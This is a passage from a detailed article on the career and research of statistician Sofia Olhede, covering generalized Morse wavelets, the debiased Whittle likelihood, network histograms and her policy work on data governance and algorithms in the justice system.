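# Sofia Olhede: the career and research of a statistician

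## Training and first posts at Imperial College, and the work on wavelets (1996–2007)

Sofia Charlotta Olhede (born 1977) is a British-Swedish statistician who works on data ordered in time, spread over space or linked in networks. She trained and first taught at Imperial College London and became a professor at University College London (UCL) in 2007. Since 2019 she has held the Chair of Statistical Data Science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

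Olhede did all her university studies at Imperial. According to her EPFL staff page, *Sofia Charlotta Olhede*, she studied for an MSci in mathematics, an undergraduate master's degree, from 1996 to 2000 and for a doctorate from 2000 to 2003. The page dates her lectureship from 2002, so she joined the teaching staff before finishing her PhD. She became a senior lecturer in 2006 and left for UCL in 2007.

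Andrew Walden supervised her thesis, "Analysis via Time, Frequency and Scale of Nonstationary Signals", according to Imperial College London's *Professor Andrew Walden*. Walden had come to the subject through industry, working on statistical signal processing for oil and gas exploration at British Petroleum from 1981 to 1990. He then moved to Imperial, where he wrote textbooks on spectral analysis and on wavelets with Don Percival. He cared about whether other people could run the methods, and his work with Olhede reflects that concern throughout.

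### Signals whose frequencies change

A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as the hourly position of an ocean buoy. Statisticians usually treat it as one outcome of a random process. A convenient assumption is that the process is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour does not change over time. The mean and variance then stay constant, and the correlation between two measurements depends only on the time between them. A stationary process has a spectrum, which describes how much of its variation occurs at each frequency. In the buoy's spectrum, a peak near two cycles a day would probably come from the tide.

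The spectrum of a tone that climbs steadily from low pitch to high is a broad plateau over all the frequencies the tone passes through. Playing the recording backwards, so that the tone falls, gives exactly the same spectrum. The plateau does not show when each frequency occurred, so a reader could easily conclude that all of them were present throughout.

Olhede still uses an ocean drifter to teach the problem. In her lecture slides *Estimation & Dependence in Space & Time*, Olhede (2024) plots the drifter's position over roughly 1,200 time steps, then its single spectrum, then a wavelet spectrum that spreads the same frequency content along the time axis. She also quotes the statistician David Thomson's remark that "both stationarity and Gaussianity are fairy tales invented for the amusement of undergraduates".

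One remedy is to cut the series into pieces and compute a spectrum for each. But a piece long enough to hold a slow oscillation is too long to date a fast one. A wavelet gets round this. It is a short oscillation, stretched and shifted along a signal to show which frequencies are present at which times. For a signal x, a wavelet ψ, a time t and a stretch (or scale) s, the wavelet transform is

W(t, s) = ∫ x(u) · (1/s) · ψ*((u − t)/s) du,

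where the star marks the complex conjugate. The result is large wherever the signal oscillates in step with the stretched wavelet. The map of |W|² over time and scale is the scalogram. Slow oscillations automatically meet a long wavelet and fast ones a short wavelet.

A wavelet's spread in time multiplied by its spread in angular frequency cannot be less than one half, so greater precision in time limits the precision possible in frequency. How close the product comes to this minimum depends on the wavelet's shape, and there were many shapes to choose from.

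### Generalized Morse wavelets

In 1988 the mathematicians Ingrid Daubechies and Thierry Paul turned the choice of wavelet shape into an optimisation problem. They fixed a region of the plane of time and scale and looked for the wavelets that keep the largest share of their energy inside it. The solution is a sequence of wavelets governed by two parameters, β and γ. Bayram and Baraniuk later used these wavelets in signal processing to estimate changing spectra, but only for β = γ = 1. Olhede and Walden (2002) worked through the general case in *Generalized Morse Wavelets*.

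The definition is simplest in terms of frequency. At angular frequency ω, the lowest-order wavelet has size

Ψ(ω) ∝ ω^β · exp(−ω^γ) for ω > 0, and zero otherwise.

As frequency increases from zero, the power ω^β rises and the exponential falls, so their product has a single hump. The parameter β controls how the hump rises from zero frequency, and γ controls how fast it decays at high frequencies. The parameter β also controls the tails of the wavelet in time, which shrink like |t|^−(β+1). Engineers call the wavelet analytic because it has no negative frequencies. It is complex-valued, and its transform gives an amplitude and a phase at every moment.

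Setting the derivative of the hump to zero gives β = γω^γ, so the peak is at ω = (β/γ)^(1/γ). For γ = 3 and β = 20, the peak is at the cube root of 6.67, which is about 1.88 radians per sample, or one cycle every 3.3 samples. Looking for a twelve-hour tide in hourly data (0.52 radians per sample) means stretching the wavelet by a factor of 1.88/0.52, or about 3.6.

Lilly and Olhede (2009), in *Higher-Order Properties of Analytic Wavelets*, later measured the wavelet's duration by P = √(βγ). Dividing P by π gives the number of oscillations that fit into its central window. With γ held at 3, raising β has this effect:

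| β | Peak (radians per sample) | Duration P | Oscillations, P/π | Approximate width of hump relative to peak, 1/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.19 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 20 | 1.88 | 7.7 | 2.5 | 13% |
| 80 | 2.99 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 6% |

Stretching the wavelet undoes the shift in its peak, so the shift hardly matters, but stretching doesn't change the number of oscillations. A wavelet with β = 80 covers twice as many cycles of the tide as one with β = 20, so it separates the tide from neighbouring frequencies about twice as finely but dates a change in the tide about half as precisely.

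Noise is a separate problem that no choice of β and γ solves. For Gaussian noise, the value of a scalogram at a single point has a standard deviation as large as its mean. Thomson had dealt with the same problem for stationary series in 1982 by applying several orthogonal windows to one record and averaging the resulting spectra. (Two functions are orthogonal when their product integrates to zero.) Olhede and Walden did the same with wavelets. For each pair (β, γ), the optimisation problem also gives wavelets of order k = 1, 2 and so on, all orthogonal to the first. The formula for the wavelet of order k multiplies the hump by a polynomial of degree k. In white noise the wavelets' errors are uncorrelated, so an equally weighted average of the scalograms from K wavelets has about 1/K of the variance of a single scalogram.

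Averaging over several wavelets blurs the result, because the higher orders spread their energy more widely. In the paper's demonstration, Olhede and Walden added noise to a signal of 256 samples and compared the result from one wavelet with the average from three, at β = 2 and γ = 1.1. The average was much cleaner and brought out the noise-free components. The case for averaging rests mainly on the orthogonality argument, since the demonstration used only one simulated record, judged by eye.

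How many orders are worth including depends on how well each one is concentrated, and here the paper put right an error. Each wavelet has an eigenvalue λ, and λ² is the share of its energy that lies inside the chosen region. The formula for λ that Daubechies and Paul had printed was wrong. Metikas and Olhede, in *Multiple Multidimensional Morse Wavelets*, an Imperial technical report of 2005 that extended the method to images, restated the corrected version:

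λ_k = Γ(r + k) / [Γ(k + 1) Γ(r − 1)] · ∫ x^k (1 − x)^(r−2) dx, taken from 0 to (C − 1)/(C + 1).

Here r = (2β + 1)/γ, Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and C > 1 sets the size of the region. For γ = 3 and β = 20, r is about 13.7. With C = 2, the first three wavelets have 99, 94 and 83 per cent of their energy inside the region, so adding a fourth or fifth would start to reduce sharpness considerably.

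Bayram and Baraniuk had concluded that no closed formula existed outside their special case, and Olhede and Walden suspected that the misprinted formula was the reason. Bayram and Baraniuk had also judged from that case that the Morse wavelets were less concentrated than the Hermite functions, the optimal windows for the rival method with a fixed window length. Olhede and Walden confirmed this for β = γ = 1. At β = 20 and γ = 3 they found the reverse for both of the region sizes they plotted, and they identified γ > 1 as the condition that makes this possible. Their comparison uses regions of equal area but different shape (a disc for the Hermite functions, a lopsided region for the wavelets). It refutes the claim that Morse wavelets are less concentrated in general, but it does not show that they are better for every signal.

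Two further papers from Imperial applied these ideas. Olhede and Walden (2003), in *Polarization phase relationships via multiple Morse wavelets. II. Data analysis*, used the averaged wavelets on three-component recordings in which the timing relations between the components appear and disappear. *A generalized demodulation approach to time-frequency projections for multicomponent signals*, also by Olhede and Walden, deals with signals that contain several changing frequencies at once. The method shifts the frequencies so that each component falls, as nearly as possible, into its own tile of the time-frequency plane, separates the components, and then reverses the shift.

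### The papers with Jonathan Lilly

Users of a wavelet family with two free parameters must choose values for them, and the 2002 paper gave no general rule for doing so. Olhede worked on this problem with Jonathan Lilly, then at Earth and Space Research in Seattle. The US National Science Foundation's physical oceanography programme funded his work, and the Imperial College Trust paid for Olhede's visit in the summer of 2006. By the time they submitted their first paper, in February 2008, she was at UCL, and other researchers had tried the wavelets on blood flow, seismic and solar magnetic data, and recordings from the nervous system.

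The popular Morlet wavelet is a complex wave under a bell-shaped Gaussian envelope, with a small correction to give it zero mean. It is intuitive but only approximately analytic, because some of its energy leaks to negative frequencies. Lilly and Olhede compared it with a Morse wavelet of the same duration. With γ = 3 and β = 10, the two were indistinguishable to the eye. They then shortened both by a factor of √10, reducing β to 1. The Morlet wavelet now leaked visibly, and its amplitude dipped in the middle, where it should be greatest.

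They then analysed a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises at a constant rate, here passing through zero. The Morlet transform broke up into irregular patches as the chirp interfered with its own mirror image at negative frequencies, but the Morse transform did not. A chirp through zero frequency is close to the hardest possible test for the Morlet wavelet, and for long wavelets the choice between the two makes little practical difference. The choice matters when the signal changes so fast that only about one oscillation fits into the window.

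In the same paper, Lilly and Olhede singled out γ = 3. If one expands the logarithm of the hump around its peak, the term that makes it lopsided is proportional to γ − 3, so it vanishes when γ = 3. This removes one source of bias from estimates of a signal's amplitude and frequency. It also helps settle which frequency a given scale stands for. The peak of the hump and the average frequency of its energy are both candidates, and in general they differ, but for γ = 3 and β = 20 both are 1.882. The agreement worsens once the wavelet is shorter than about one oscillation. Lilly and Olhede named the γ = 3 group "Airy wavelets" after the Airy function, from which they derive.

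Lilly and Olhede (2012), in *Generalized Morse Wavelets as a Superfamily of Analytic Wavelets*, then showed how much of the existing stock the one formula covers. They were impatient with papers that ran several wavelets over the same signal to see which was "better", and argued that most of the candidates were points on a single map:

| Setting | Known wavelet or filter |
|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Cauchy wavelet |
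| γ = 2 | Derivative of Gaussian |
| γ = 3 | Airy wavelet |
| γ → 0, P fixed | Lognormal, or log Gabor |
| γ → ∞, P fixed | Shannon wavelet |
| β → ∞, γ fixed | Complex exponentials, as in Fourier analysis |
| β = γ = 0 | Analytic filter |
| β = 22, γ = 0.1 | Bessel wavelet (close approximation) |

The Bessel wavelet does not formally belong to the family, though its squared overlap with one member is 0.9995 and the two curves look the same. The Morlet wavelet is not a member either, but Lilly and Olhede claimed that the Airy wavelet serves the same purpose better. Among members with whole-number values of γ, the Airy wavelet is the closest to a Gaussian at a given duration, closer than the Morlet, and the most concentrated except at very short durations. Lilly and Olhede recommended it as a starting point for general use, with exceptions. For instance, a larger γ may be preferable near the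 highest frequency that the sampling can capture, because the wavelet then decays faster.

Lilly distributed the code free in a toolbox for MATLAB, MathWorks' technical computing environment, and MathWorks then built the wavelets into MATLAB itself. MathWorks' *cwt*, the current documentation of MATLAB's continuous wavelet transform, dates the function to release R2016b and lists its default as a Morse wavelet with γ = 3 and a "time-bandwidth product" of 60. That product is P² = βγ, so the default β is 20, as in the worked example above. These defaults have been in place from the beginning. The University of Potsdam's *Calculating the Continuous 1-D Wavelet Transform with the new Function cwt* (2017) reported the same two numbers within months of the release, and welcomed defaults that spare users much thought about settings. The Morlet wavelet is still available.

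MathWorks' accompanying guide, *Morse Wavelets*, calls Olhede and Walden's article the "seminal paper" on the family and justifies γ = 3 with Lilly and Olhede's results on symmetry and concentration. The guide gives a formula only for the lowest-order wavelet. Olhede and Walden had studied the family in order to average over several orders, but the default transform does not do this, and Lilly and Olhede had also set the higher orders aside. Olhede and Walden also showed in 2002 that a complex-valued signal needs a pair of wavelets, one for positive and one for negative frequencies, and MathWorks' software returns both parts for such data. MathWorks illustrates this with the track of a subsurface float caught in an ocean eddy, using east and north displacement as the real and imaginary parts. The float's clockwise circling appears in one of the two scalograms.

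## University College London: time series methods and networks with Patrick Wolfe (2007–2019)

Olhede joined UCL as a full professor, according to EPFL. Her chair was in statistics. The Law Society's *Sofia Olhede*, a profile from her UCL years, also lists her as honorary professor of computer science and senior research associate of mathematics.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, awarded her several grants in this period. She held an EPSRC Springboard fellowship and a five-year Leadership Fellowship, according to AMLD's *Sofia Olhede*, a conference speaker biography. Times Higher Education's *Grant winners* (2010) lists the Leadership Fellowship at £990,010, under the title "High dimensional models for multivariate time series analysis". A multivariate series records several quantities at once, such as a drifting buoy's eastward and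 northward velocity. In 2015 EPSRC awarded her another £366,000 to model very large collections of point processes, which are random patterns of points in time or space, such as the positions of trees in a forest. She received a European Research Council grant in 2016.

### The debiased Whittle likelihood

The wavelet methods from her years at Imperial describe a signal without assuming a model of how it arose. An oceanographer who has a model needs to estimate its parameters, such as how long a drifting buoy's velocity stays correlated with its earlier velocity. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameter values under which the observed record is most probable. For n regularly spaced measurements of a Gaussian process, each evaluation of the likelihood takes about n² operations, which is slow for long records and impractical for thousands of them.

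In 1953 Peter Whittle published a much cheaper approximation. It starts from the periodogram I(ω), the squared size of the record's Fourier transform at frequency ω, which is a rough estimate of the spectrum. If f(ω; θ) is the spectrum that the model predicts for parameters θ, Whittle's method chooses the θ that maximises

ℓ(θ) = −Σ [log f(ω; θ) + I(ω)/f(ω; θ)],

where the sum runs over the n frequencies of the discrete Fourier transform. Each term is largest when f equals I, so the fit pulls the model's spectrum towards the periodogram. The work grows only as n log n. For a record of 100,000 values, n² is ten billion, while n log n (to base 2) is under two million.

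But on average, the periodogram of a finite record differs from the true spectrum. Olhede worked on this bias with Adam Sykulski, Arthur Guillaumin, Jeffrey Early and her earlier collaborator Jonathan Lilly. In *The De-Biased Whittle Likelihood*, Sykulski, Olhede and colleagues (2016) traced it to blurring and aliasing. Blurring comes from cutting the record off at both ends, which spreads power from each frequency into the others. If the spectrum falls steeply, power leaking from the strong low frequencies swamps the weak high ones, making the spectrum look flatter than it is. Aliasing comes from measuring at intervals. In hourly data, an oscillation that repeats every 50 minutes is indistinguishable from one that repeats every five hours. Lengthening the record reduces blurring but not aliasing, which depends on the time between measurements.

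Sykulski and colleagues left the periodogram alone and changed what the method compares it with. In place of the true spectrum they put the expected periodogram, the average periodogram that the model would produce in a record of the same length and sampling. For measurements one time unit apart it is

f̄(ω; θ) = 2 Re Σ (1 − τ/n) s(τ; θ) e^(−iωτ) − s(0; θ), summed over τ = 0, 1, …, n − 1,

where s(τ; θ) is the model's covariance between values τ steps apart and Re means the real part. The factor 1 − τ/n accounts for blurring: a record of 1,000 values contains 999 pairs one step apart but only 100 pairs that are 900 steps apart. Aliasing needs no correction of its own, because the formula uses the covariance only at the spacings that actually occur in the data.

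The substitution is simple, and Sykulski and colleagues presented the way they computed it as their innovation. Computing the blurred spectrum directly requires numerical integration at every frequency for every trial value of θ. The formula above needs only one fast Fourier transform of the covariances for each trial value, so the number of operations stays of order n log n. They also proved that the error of the estimates shrinks as n^(−1/2), the best possible rate, even when the spectrum has jumps, which the standard theory for Whittle's method does not allow. The proof requires the spectrum to be bounded and to stay away from zero. The method is still an approximation to exact maximum likelihood because it ignores the correlations that blurring creates between frequencies.

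The simulations used the Matérn process, whose spectrum is A²/(ω² + c²)^α. Here A sets the size of the fluctuations, 1/c is the damping time over which the process loses its memory, and α controls how steeply the spectrum falls. For each of 20 values of α between 0.6 and 2.5, Sykulski and colleagues generated 10,000 series of 1,000 values and estimated all three parameters. They also tried two established remedies for blurring, each with and without the new correction: tapering, which reweights the record to reduce leakage, and differencing, which models the change from each value to the next. The averages, as percentages of the true parameter values, were as follows:

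| Data used | Bias, standard | Bias, debiased | Root-mean-square error, standard | Root-mean-square error, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain periodogram | 23.7% | 4.0% | 26.7% | 13.8% |
| Tapered | 18.1% | 2.6% | 23.1% | 14.4% |
| Differenced | 19.0% | 1.2% | 22.1% | 9.0% |

Tapering and differencing do nothing about aliasing, so neither achieves much alone. However, the correction did not make the estimates less scattered, and with the plain periodogram their standard deviation rose from 10.3 to 13.0 per cent. This is probably partly because the standard method, under severe aliasing, kept reaching the lowest permitted value of α and so returned nearly the same wrong answer each time.

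A further simulation compared the debiased method with exact maximum likelihood for estimating c from 1,024 values with a steep spectrum. The debiased method, applied to differenced data, had a root-mean-square error of 2.21 per cent, against 2.20 for maximum likelihood, and took 0.16 seconds instead of 4.3. Another fast method, by Anitescu and colleagues, was just as accurate but took 2.0 seconds, or 0.44 in a simplified version. The standard Whittle estimate had a bias of 108 per cent, but it was computed without differencing, so this comparison exaggerates the new method's advantage. In a fairer comparison, between the tapered versions, the correction reduced the bias from 25.6 per cent to 0.02.

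### Ocean drifters

The Global Drifter Program had deployed more than 23,000 freely drifting instruments, tracked by satellite, and collected over 100 million data points. Sykulski and colleagues took three 50-day hourly tracks, from the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, and treated each drifter's velocity as a complex-valued series. Drifters tend to circle because the Earth rotates, which puts a spike on one side of the spectrum. The Matérn model has no such spike, so the researchers fitted it to the other side.

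| Ocean | Damping time in days: exact likelihood | Debiased | Standard | Spectral slope: exact likelihood | Debiased | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 10.7 | 9.8 | 30.2 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Pacific | 10.6 | 11.8 | 19.6 | 1.83 | 1.89 | 1.57 |
| Indian | 21.8 | 19.9 | 40.0 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.55 |

The standard method made every slope too shallow, as expected from leakage, and gave damping times 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as exact likelihood did. The debiased damping times were all within 12 per cent of the exact-likelihood values. The results for diffusivity, the rate at which particles spread, were less consistent. In the Indian Ocean, the standard estimate of 31,200 square metres per second was closer to the exact-likelihood estimate of 30,500 than the debiased estimate of 22,700 was. Diffusivity depends on the spectrum at zero frequency, about which a 50-day record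 provides little information.

Exact likelihood took 21 to 32 seconds per track, while the debiased method took about a tenth of a second, which cuts the time for the whole database from years to days. The true ocean parameters are unknown, so the drifter data can only show that the two methods agree, and the evidence that the debiased method is accurate comes from the simulations.

The method also assumes that the series is stationary, which may not be true of data from a drifter that passes from one current into another. The publication list on *Networks in Time and Space*, a page in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, includes a 2017 paper by the same five people on nonstationary ocean series. It also includes a 2022 extension of the debiased likelihood to spatial data, by Guillaumin, Sykulski, Olhede and Frederik Simons.

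### Patrick Wolfe and the network histogram

Patrick Wolfe came to UCL in 2012. He had degrees in electrical engineering and music from the University of Illinois and a Cambridge doctorate from 2003, the same year as Olhede's, and he had taught at Cambridge and Harvard. He became founding executive director of UCL's Big Data Institute, according to Purdue's *Provost Patrick Wolfe*, and later left for Purdue University in Indiana. He and Olhede later wrote about algorithms in society, but their main joint research is on networks.

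A network is a set of objects (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. In a common model, the stochastic blockmodel, the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on which groups they belong to. *Stochastic block models*, a 2019 comparison of variants, traces the model to social scientists who wanted to describe groups of friends. With two groups, the model needs only three numbers: the chance of a link within each group and the chance of a link between them. Real networks are rarely that simple, and a fixed number of groups explains less as a network grows.

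*Network histograms and universality of blockmodel approximation* (Olhede and Wolfe, 2014) keeps the blockmodel but drops the assumption that it generated the data. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, acknowledges an EPSRC Leadership Fellowship, almost certainly Olhede's, so a grant for time series seems to have paid for some of the work on networks.

They assumed instead that the network comes from a graphon, a symmetric function f(x, y) on the unit square. Each node i has a hidden number ξᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and nodes i and j link with probability ρ·f(ξᵢ, ξⱼ). The graphon averages 1 over the square, so ρ is the expected share of possible links that are present. A blockmodel is the special case in which f is constant on each of a set of rectangles. Shuffling the positions along both axes in the same way changes f but not the distribution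 of networks. Because the ξᵢ are hidden, data can reveal f only up to such a shuffle.

The network histogram estimates f from a single observed network. It sorts the n nodes into groups of size h, with any left over joining the last group, and looks for the grouping with the highest likelihood. It then calculates the share of possible links present between each pair of groups and divides these shares by the overall density of links to estimate f.

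A histogram of people's heights uses flat-topped bars to approximate a smooth curve. This works because the curve barely changes across the width of one bar. Olhede and Wolfe call the blockmodel "universal" for the same reason. If f is reasonably smooth, enough small blocks will approximate it, whatever its shape. The fitted groups are therefore closer to histogram bins and need not be real communities. Many different groupings can represent the same network equally well.

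### Choosing the group size

Large groups blur the graphon, and small ones leave too few links in each block to estimate anything. For a differentiable graphon whose slope never exceeds M, Olhede and Wolfe bounded the average squared error, for large n, by

2M²(h/n)² + M²/n + 1/(h²ρ).

The first term is the blurring and grows with h. The last is the random variation in a block's share of links and falls with h. The middle term, which does not involve h, arises because the nodes' hidden numbers are scattered irregularly. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives h⁴ = n²/(2M²ρ), and so

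h* = (2M²ρ)^(−1/4) · √n.

Take f(x, y) = ½ + (x + y)/2, which averages 1 as required. Its slope is ½ in each direction, so M² = ¼ + ¼ = ½. With n = 1,024 nodes and ρ = 1/16, the quantity 2M²ρ is 1/16, its power of −¼ is 2, and √n is 32. The best group size is therefore 64, which gives 16 groups. Halving or doubling it roughly doubles the bound:

| Group size h | Number of groups | Blurring | Random variation | Total bound |
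|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0.0010 | 0.0156 | 0.0171 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.0039 | 0.0039 | 0.0083 |
| 128 | 8 | 0.0156 | 0.0010 | 0.0171 |

The square root of 0.0083 is about 0.09, a fairly small error for a graphon that ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. Quadrupling the number of nodes at the same density would double both the group size and the number of groups, while lowering the density would require larger groups.

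M is unknown in practice, so Olhede and Wolfe estimated it by sorting the nodes by their number of links and fitting a straight line through the middle of the sorted list. They pointed out that this estimate can be too low, which makes the groups too large. A network can have plenty of structure even when all its nodes have the same expected number of links, and the sorted list is then too flat.

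### Political weblogs and school friendships

The weblog data are a snapshot of American political blogs from 8 February 2005, just after a presidential election. Olhede and Wolfe used the 1,224 blogs with at least one link, 586 of them liberal and 638 conservative. These had 16,715 of 748,476 possible links, a density of 2.2 per cent. The rule for h gave 72 to 74, and they chose 72, which divides the blogs into exactly 17 groups.

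The fit did not use the blogs' politics, but the division between liberals and conservatives is the most obvious feature of the result, and nearly 40 per cent of the blocks contain no links. A two-group blockmodel would also have found this division, but it would not have shown that the most densely connected groups on each side also link considerably to the other side. Of the 20 most influential liberal blogs, 19 fell into one of these groups, and 17 of the top 20 conservative blogs fell into another.

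The friendship data come from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health and cover one American high school and its feeder school. Students named up to five friends of each gender, and Olhede and Wolfe counted a link between two students if either had named the other. After removing 26 students who had no links or lacked background data, they had 1,122 students and 5,048 links, a density of 0.8 per cent. They reduced the suggested group size from 69 or 70 to 66, which again gave 17 equal groups.

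They then rearranged the same fitted groups in several ways. Ordering them by race separated most white students from most black students, with fewer links between the two. Ordering by school year showed a stronger split between the two schools, which taught grades 7–8 and grades 9–12, and another split between grades 7 and 8. In the high school, students from different years mixed more, except for those in grade 12. When they ordered the groups by how many friends the students had named, the blocks became denser from one end to the other, with no sign that students tended to link to others who had named a similar number.

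This network is a harder case for the method. A typical block between two groups would hold about 35 links, compared with 116 for the blogs, so the individual shares are noisier. The theory also requires the average number of links per node to keep growing with the size of the network. That average cannot keep growing here because each student may name at most ten friends.

### The missing order and the uninformative labels

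The error bound applies to a histogram built by an "oracle", statisticians' word for someone who knows things no analyst does, in this case ρ and the order of the nodes' hidden numbers. Olhede and Wolfe used the oracle to establish how well a histogram with a given group size could do at best, and so to choose the size. For groupings estimated from the data, they relied on an earlier paper of theirs, which proved that the estimate still converges to the graphon as long as h²ρ grows faster than log³ n.

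In 2015, Chao Gao, Yu Lu and Harrison Zhou showed that without an oracle for the order, the squared error in the link probabilities can shrink at the rate (log n)/n and no faster, for smooth graphons at a fixed density. The oracle bound shrinks as 1/n. The two results measure error slightly differently, but the comparison suggests that not knowing the order increases the error by a factor of only about log n.

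There are more than 10^1,400 ways to divide 1,224 blogs into 17 groups of 72, and Olhede and Wolfe accepted that an exact search for the best grouping is infeasible. Their program swaps two or three nodes at a time between groups until no swap it tries raises the likelihood. They ran it from several hundred random starts, inspected the best 5 per cent of the results, and repeatedly shuffled the best result to see whether it would improve. This is sensible practice but doesn't guarantee finding the best grouping. Gao, Lu and Zhou's optimal method doesn't help, since it also requires a search over all groupings.

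The graphon model also treats the nodes as exchangeable, meaning that reordering their labels changes no probabilities. Yet analysts nearly always know something about their nodes. Olhede and Wolfe defended the assumption as a baseline, much as one might cluster data without looking at the labels and then use them to interpret the clusters, as they did with race and school year. This answers the objection if the labels are only needed for interpretation, but not if links affect one another, as when two people meet through a mutual friend, because the model's links are independent once the hidden numbers are fixed. *Tractably Modelling Dependence in Networks Beyond Exchangeability* (Wu, Olhede and Wolfe, 2020) studies networks whose links do depend on one another. To keep the problem manageable, the proofs put the links in an order and bound the dependence between two of them by a quantity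 that shrinks geometrically with their distance in that order.

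## The Alan Turing Institute, public appointments and honours (2015–2019)

In March 2014 the British chancellor, George Osborne, announced that the government would set up a national institute for data science. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, had called for one in a letter to the prime minister, "Age of Algorithms". Five universities, selected by international peer review, were to run it: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick. EPSRC, which had paid for much of Olhede's research, joined as the sixth partner. By late 2015 the Alan Turing Institute had £77 million of funding and planned to house 200 researchers at the British Library in London, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute* (2015). It worked at first on data science, a mixture of statistics, mathematics and computer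 science. By its own account, it added artificial intelligence in 2017, when the government recommended it.

Olhede was on the multi-university team that set up the Alan Turing Institute, and she was UCL's university liaison director there for 2015–2016. She also chaired the science committee that put together the institute's first scientific programme, which was worth £500,000 and consisted largely of workshops. The organisers reviewed over 100 proposals and hosted over 30 events. She then chaired the first round of recruitment, in which the universities jointly hired 13 data scientists.

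These figures come from her own biography, as reproduced by EPFL. A 2015 article from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, an international learned society, gives them some support. It reports 17 workshops already scheduled between September and late December, with more to follow, and names Olhede and Wolfe among the researchers involved. The workshops were meant to map the state of the field and bring mathematicians and computer scientists together. They were also cheap, averaging less than £17,000 each even if they took the whole £500,000.

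### Two working groups on machine learning and data

Olhede sat on the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Peter Donnelly, an Oxford statistician, chaired the group of 14, which included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Its report, *Machine learning*, came out in April 2017.

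Among other things, the group recommended that schools teach the key ideas of machine learning within five years, and that the government consider paying for new master's courses and train more doctoral students. It also wanted postgraduates in the field to study ethics. The group asked the government to release more public data in machine-readable form, and to allow restricted access under binding legal terms where general release would be unsafe. It gave UK Biobank, a store of health data for researchers, as an example of how such terms could work.

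The group was more cautious about regulation. It opposed a single governance structure for all machine learning and preferred to let each sector handle its own uses, since a medical diagnosis and a film recommendation raise different problems. But it accepted that the data behind these systems needed a new framework, and it left the design of that framework to a parallel study by the Royal Society and the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences.

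Olhede was a member of that study's working group too, according to AMLD. The plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the lawyer Genevra Richardson chaired it. The group reported in June 2017, and the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017) summarises its two main recommendations. The first was a set of principles under one overriding aim, that systems for governing data should promote "human flourishing". Four more specific principles follow from it:

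- protect individual and collective rights and interests;
- make trade-offs openly, accountably and inclusively;
- look for good practice and learn from both success and failure;
- strengthen existing democratic governance.

The second recommendation was an independent body to watch over the whole field, set standards and propose solutions where interests conflict. Existing regulators would remain, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. The group thought those regulators did much of what was needed but worked too separately, so conflicts between individual and collective interests could go unnoticed.

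In November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to the Royal Society's *Data management and use*. The centre resembled the proposed body, though the timing alone does not establish that the academies' report prompted it. The principles are harder to apply. Hardly anyone would argue against human flourishing, but Olhede, writing with Wolfe a year later, conceded that an aim that seems simple raises many questions when worked out in detail.

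### Writing on algorithms in society

That remark comes from an article that grew out of a Royal Society meeting. According to the Jean Golding Institute's *The Growing Ubiquity of Algorithms in Society*, the meeting took place on 30–31 October 2017 and had speakers from law, computer science, economics, education, design and statistics. The society's *Philosophical Transactions* then devoted an issue to the subject, and Olhede and Wolfe (2018) introduced that issue in *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*.

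Olhede and Wolfe start by distinguishing explanation from prediction. A statistician who wants to explain something writes down a simple rule for how the data arose. Someone who only wants to predict can use a rule of any complexity if its forecasts are good. They imagine a hiring program that considers the font of an applicant's CV. The font might help to predict who does well in the job, but it might also be correlated with gender or ethnicity, and nobody could tell without seeing how the program uses it. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. In one case they cite, a city let residents report damaged streets by mobile phone, and the reports reflected where the phones were. Deleting gender or race from the data doesn't always help either, because other variables may still be correlated with them, and the analyst no longer has the information needed to measure and correct the bias.

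They are more tentative about accountability. They point out that an accurate description of an algorithm can explain nothing, for example if it states only that the algorithm is a neural network with ten layers and names the measure of error used in training. The amount of explanation should depend on what is at stake, and a refusal of parole or a mortgage calls for more than most decisions. To show why blame is hard to assign, they compare an algorithm to a recipe and the data to the ingredients, either of which can spoil a dish. The designer also has to decide what good performance means, since a program with the best average result may treat a few people very badly, and limiting the worst outcomes makes the average result worse. Olhede and Wolfe ask which of these choices could make a designer liable for negligence. They don't answer, but they suggest that technical standards could partly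 substitute for legislation if it lags behind.

The two also wrote short columns for *Significance*, a statistics magazine for general readers. In *When algorithms go wrong, who is liable?*, Olhede and Wolfe (2017) took up the same legal problem and expected automated decisions to change how people think about both algorithms and the law. The following May, in *The AI Spring of 2018*, Olhede and Wolfe (2018) considered what the international race for dominance in artificial intelligence would mean for statisticians.

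### The Law Society commission

In June 2018 the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, opened a public inquiry into algorithms in the justice system. Its three commissioners were Olhede, Christina Blacklaws and Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics at the University of Birmingham. Blacklaws, who had written for the *Philosophical Transactions* issue, was about to become the society's president. The Law Gazette named Blacklaws as chair at the launch, while the Law Society's profile of Olhede lists Olhede as a co-chair. The three guest commissioners were Andrea Coomber of the legal charity JUSTICE, William Blair of Queen Mary University of London and the *Financial Times* journalist Madhumita Murgia.

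Police use of facial recognition was already in dispute. At the launch Blacklaws said that the system used at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival had been wrong 98 per cent of the time and had falsely reported a suspect 102 times. The percentage appears to be the share of alerts that were false, not the share of passers-by whom the system misidentified. When very few people in a large crowd are wanted, even a fairly accurate system will raise mostly false alarms, which still matter to the people stopped.

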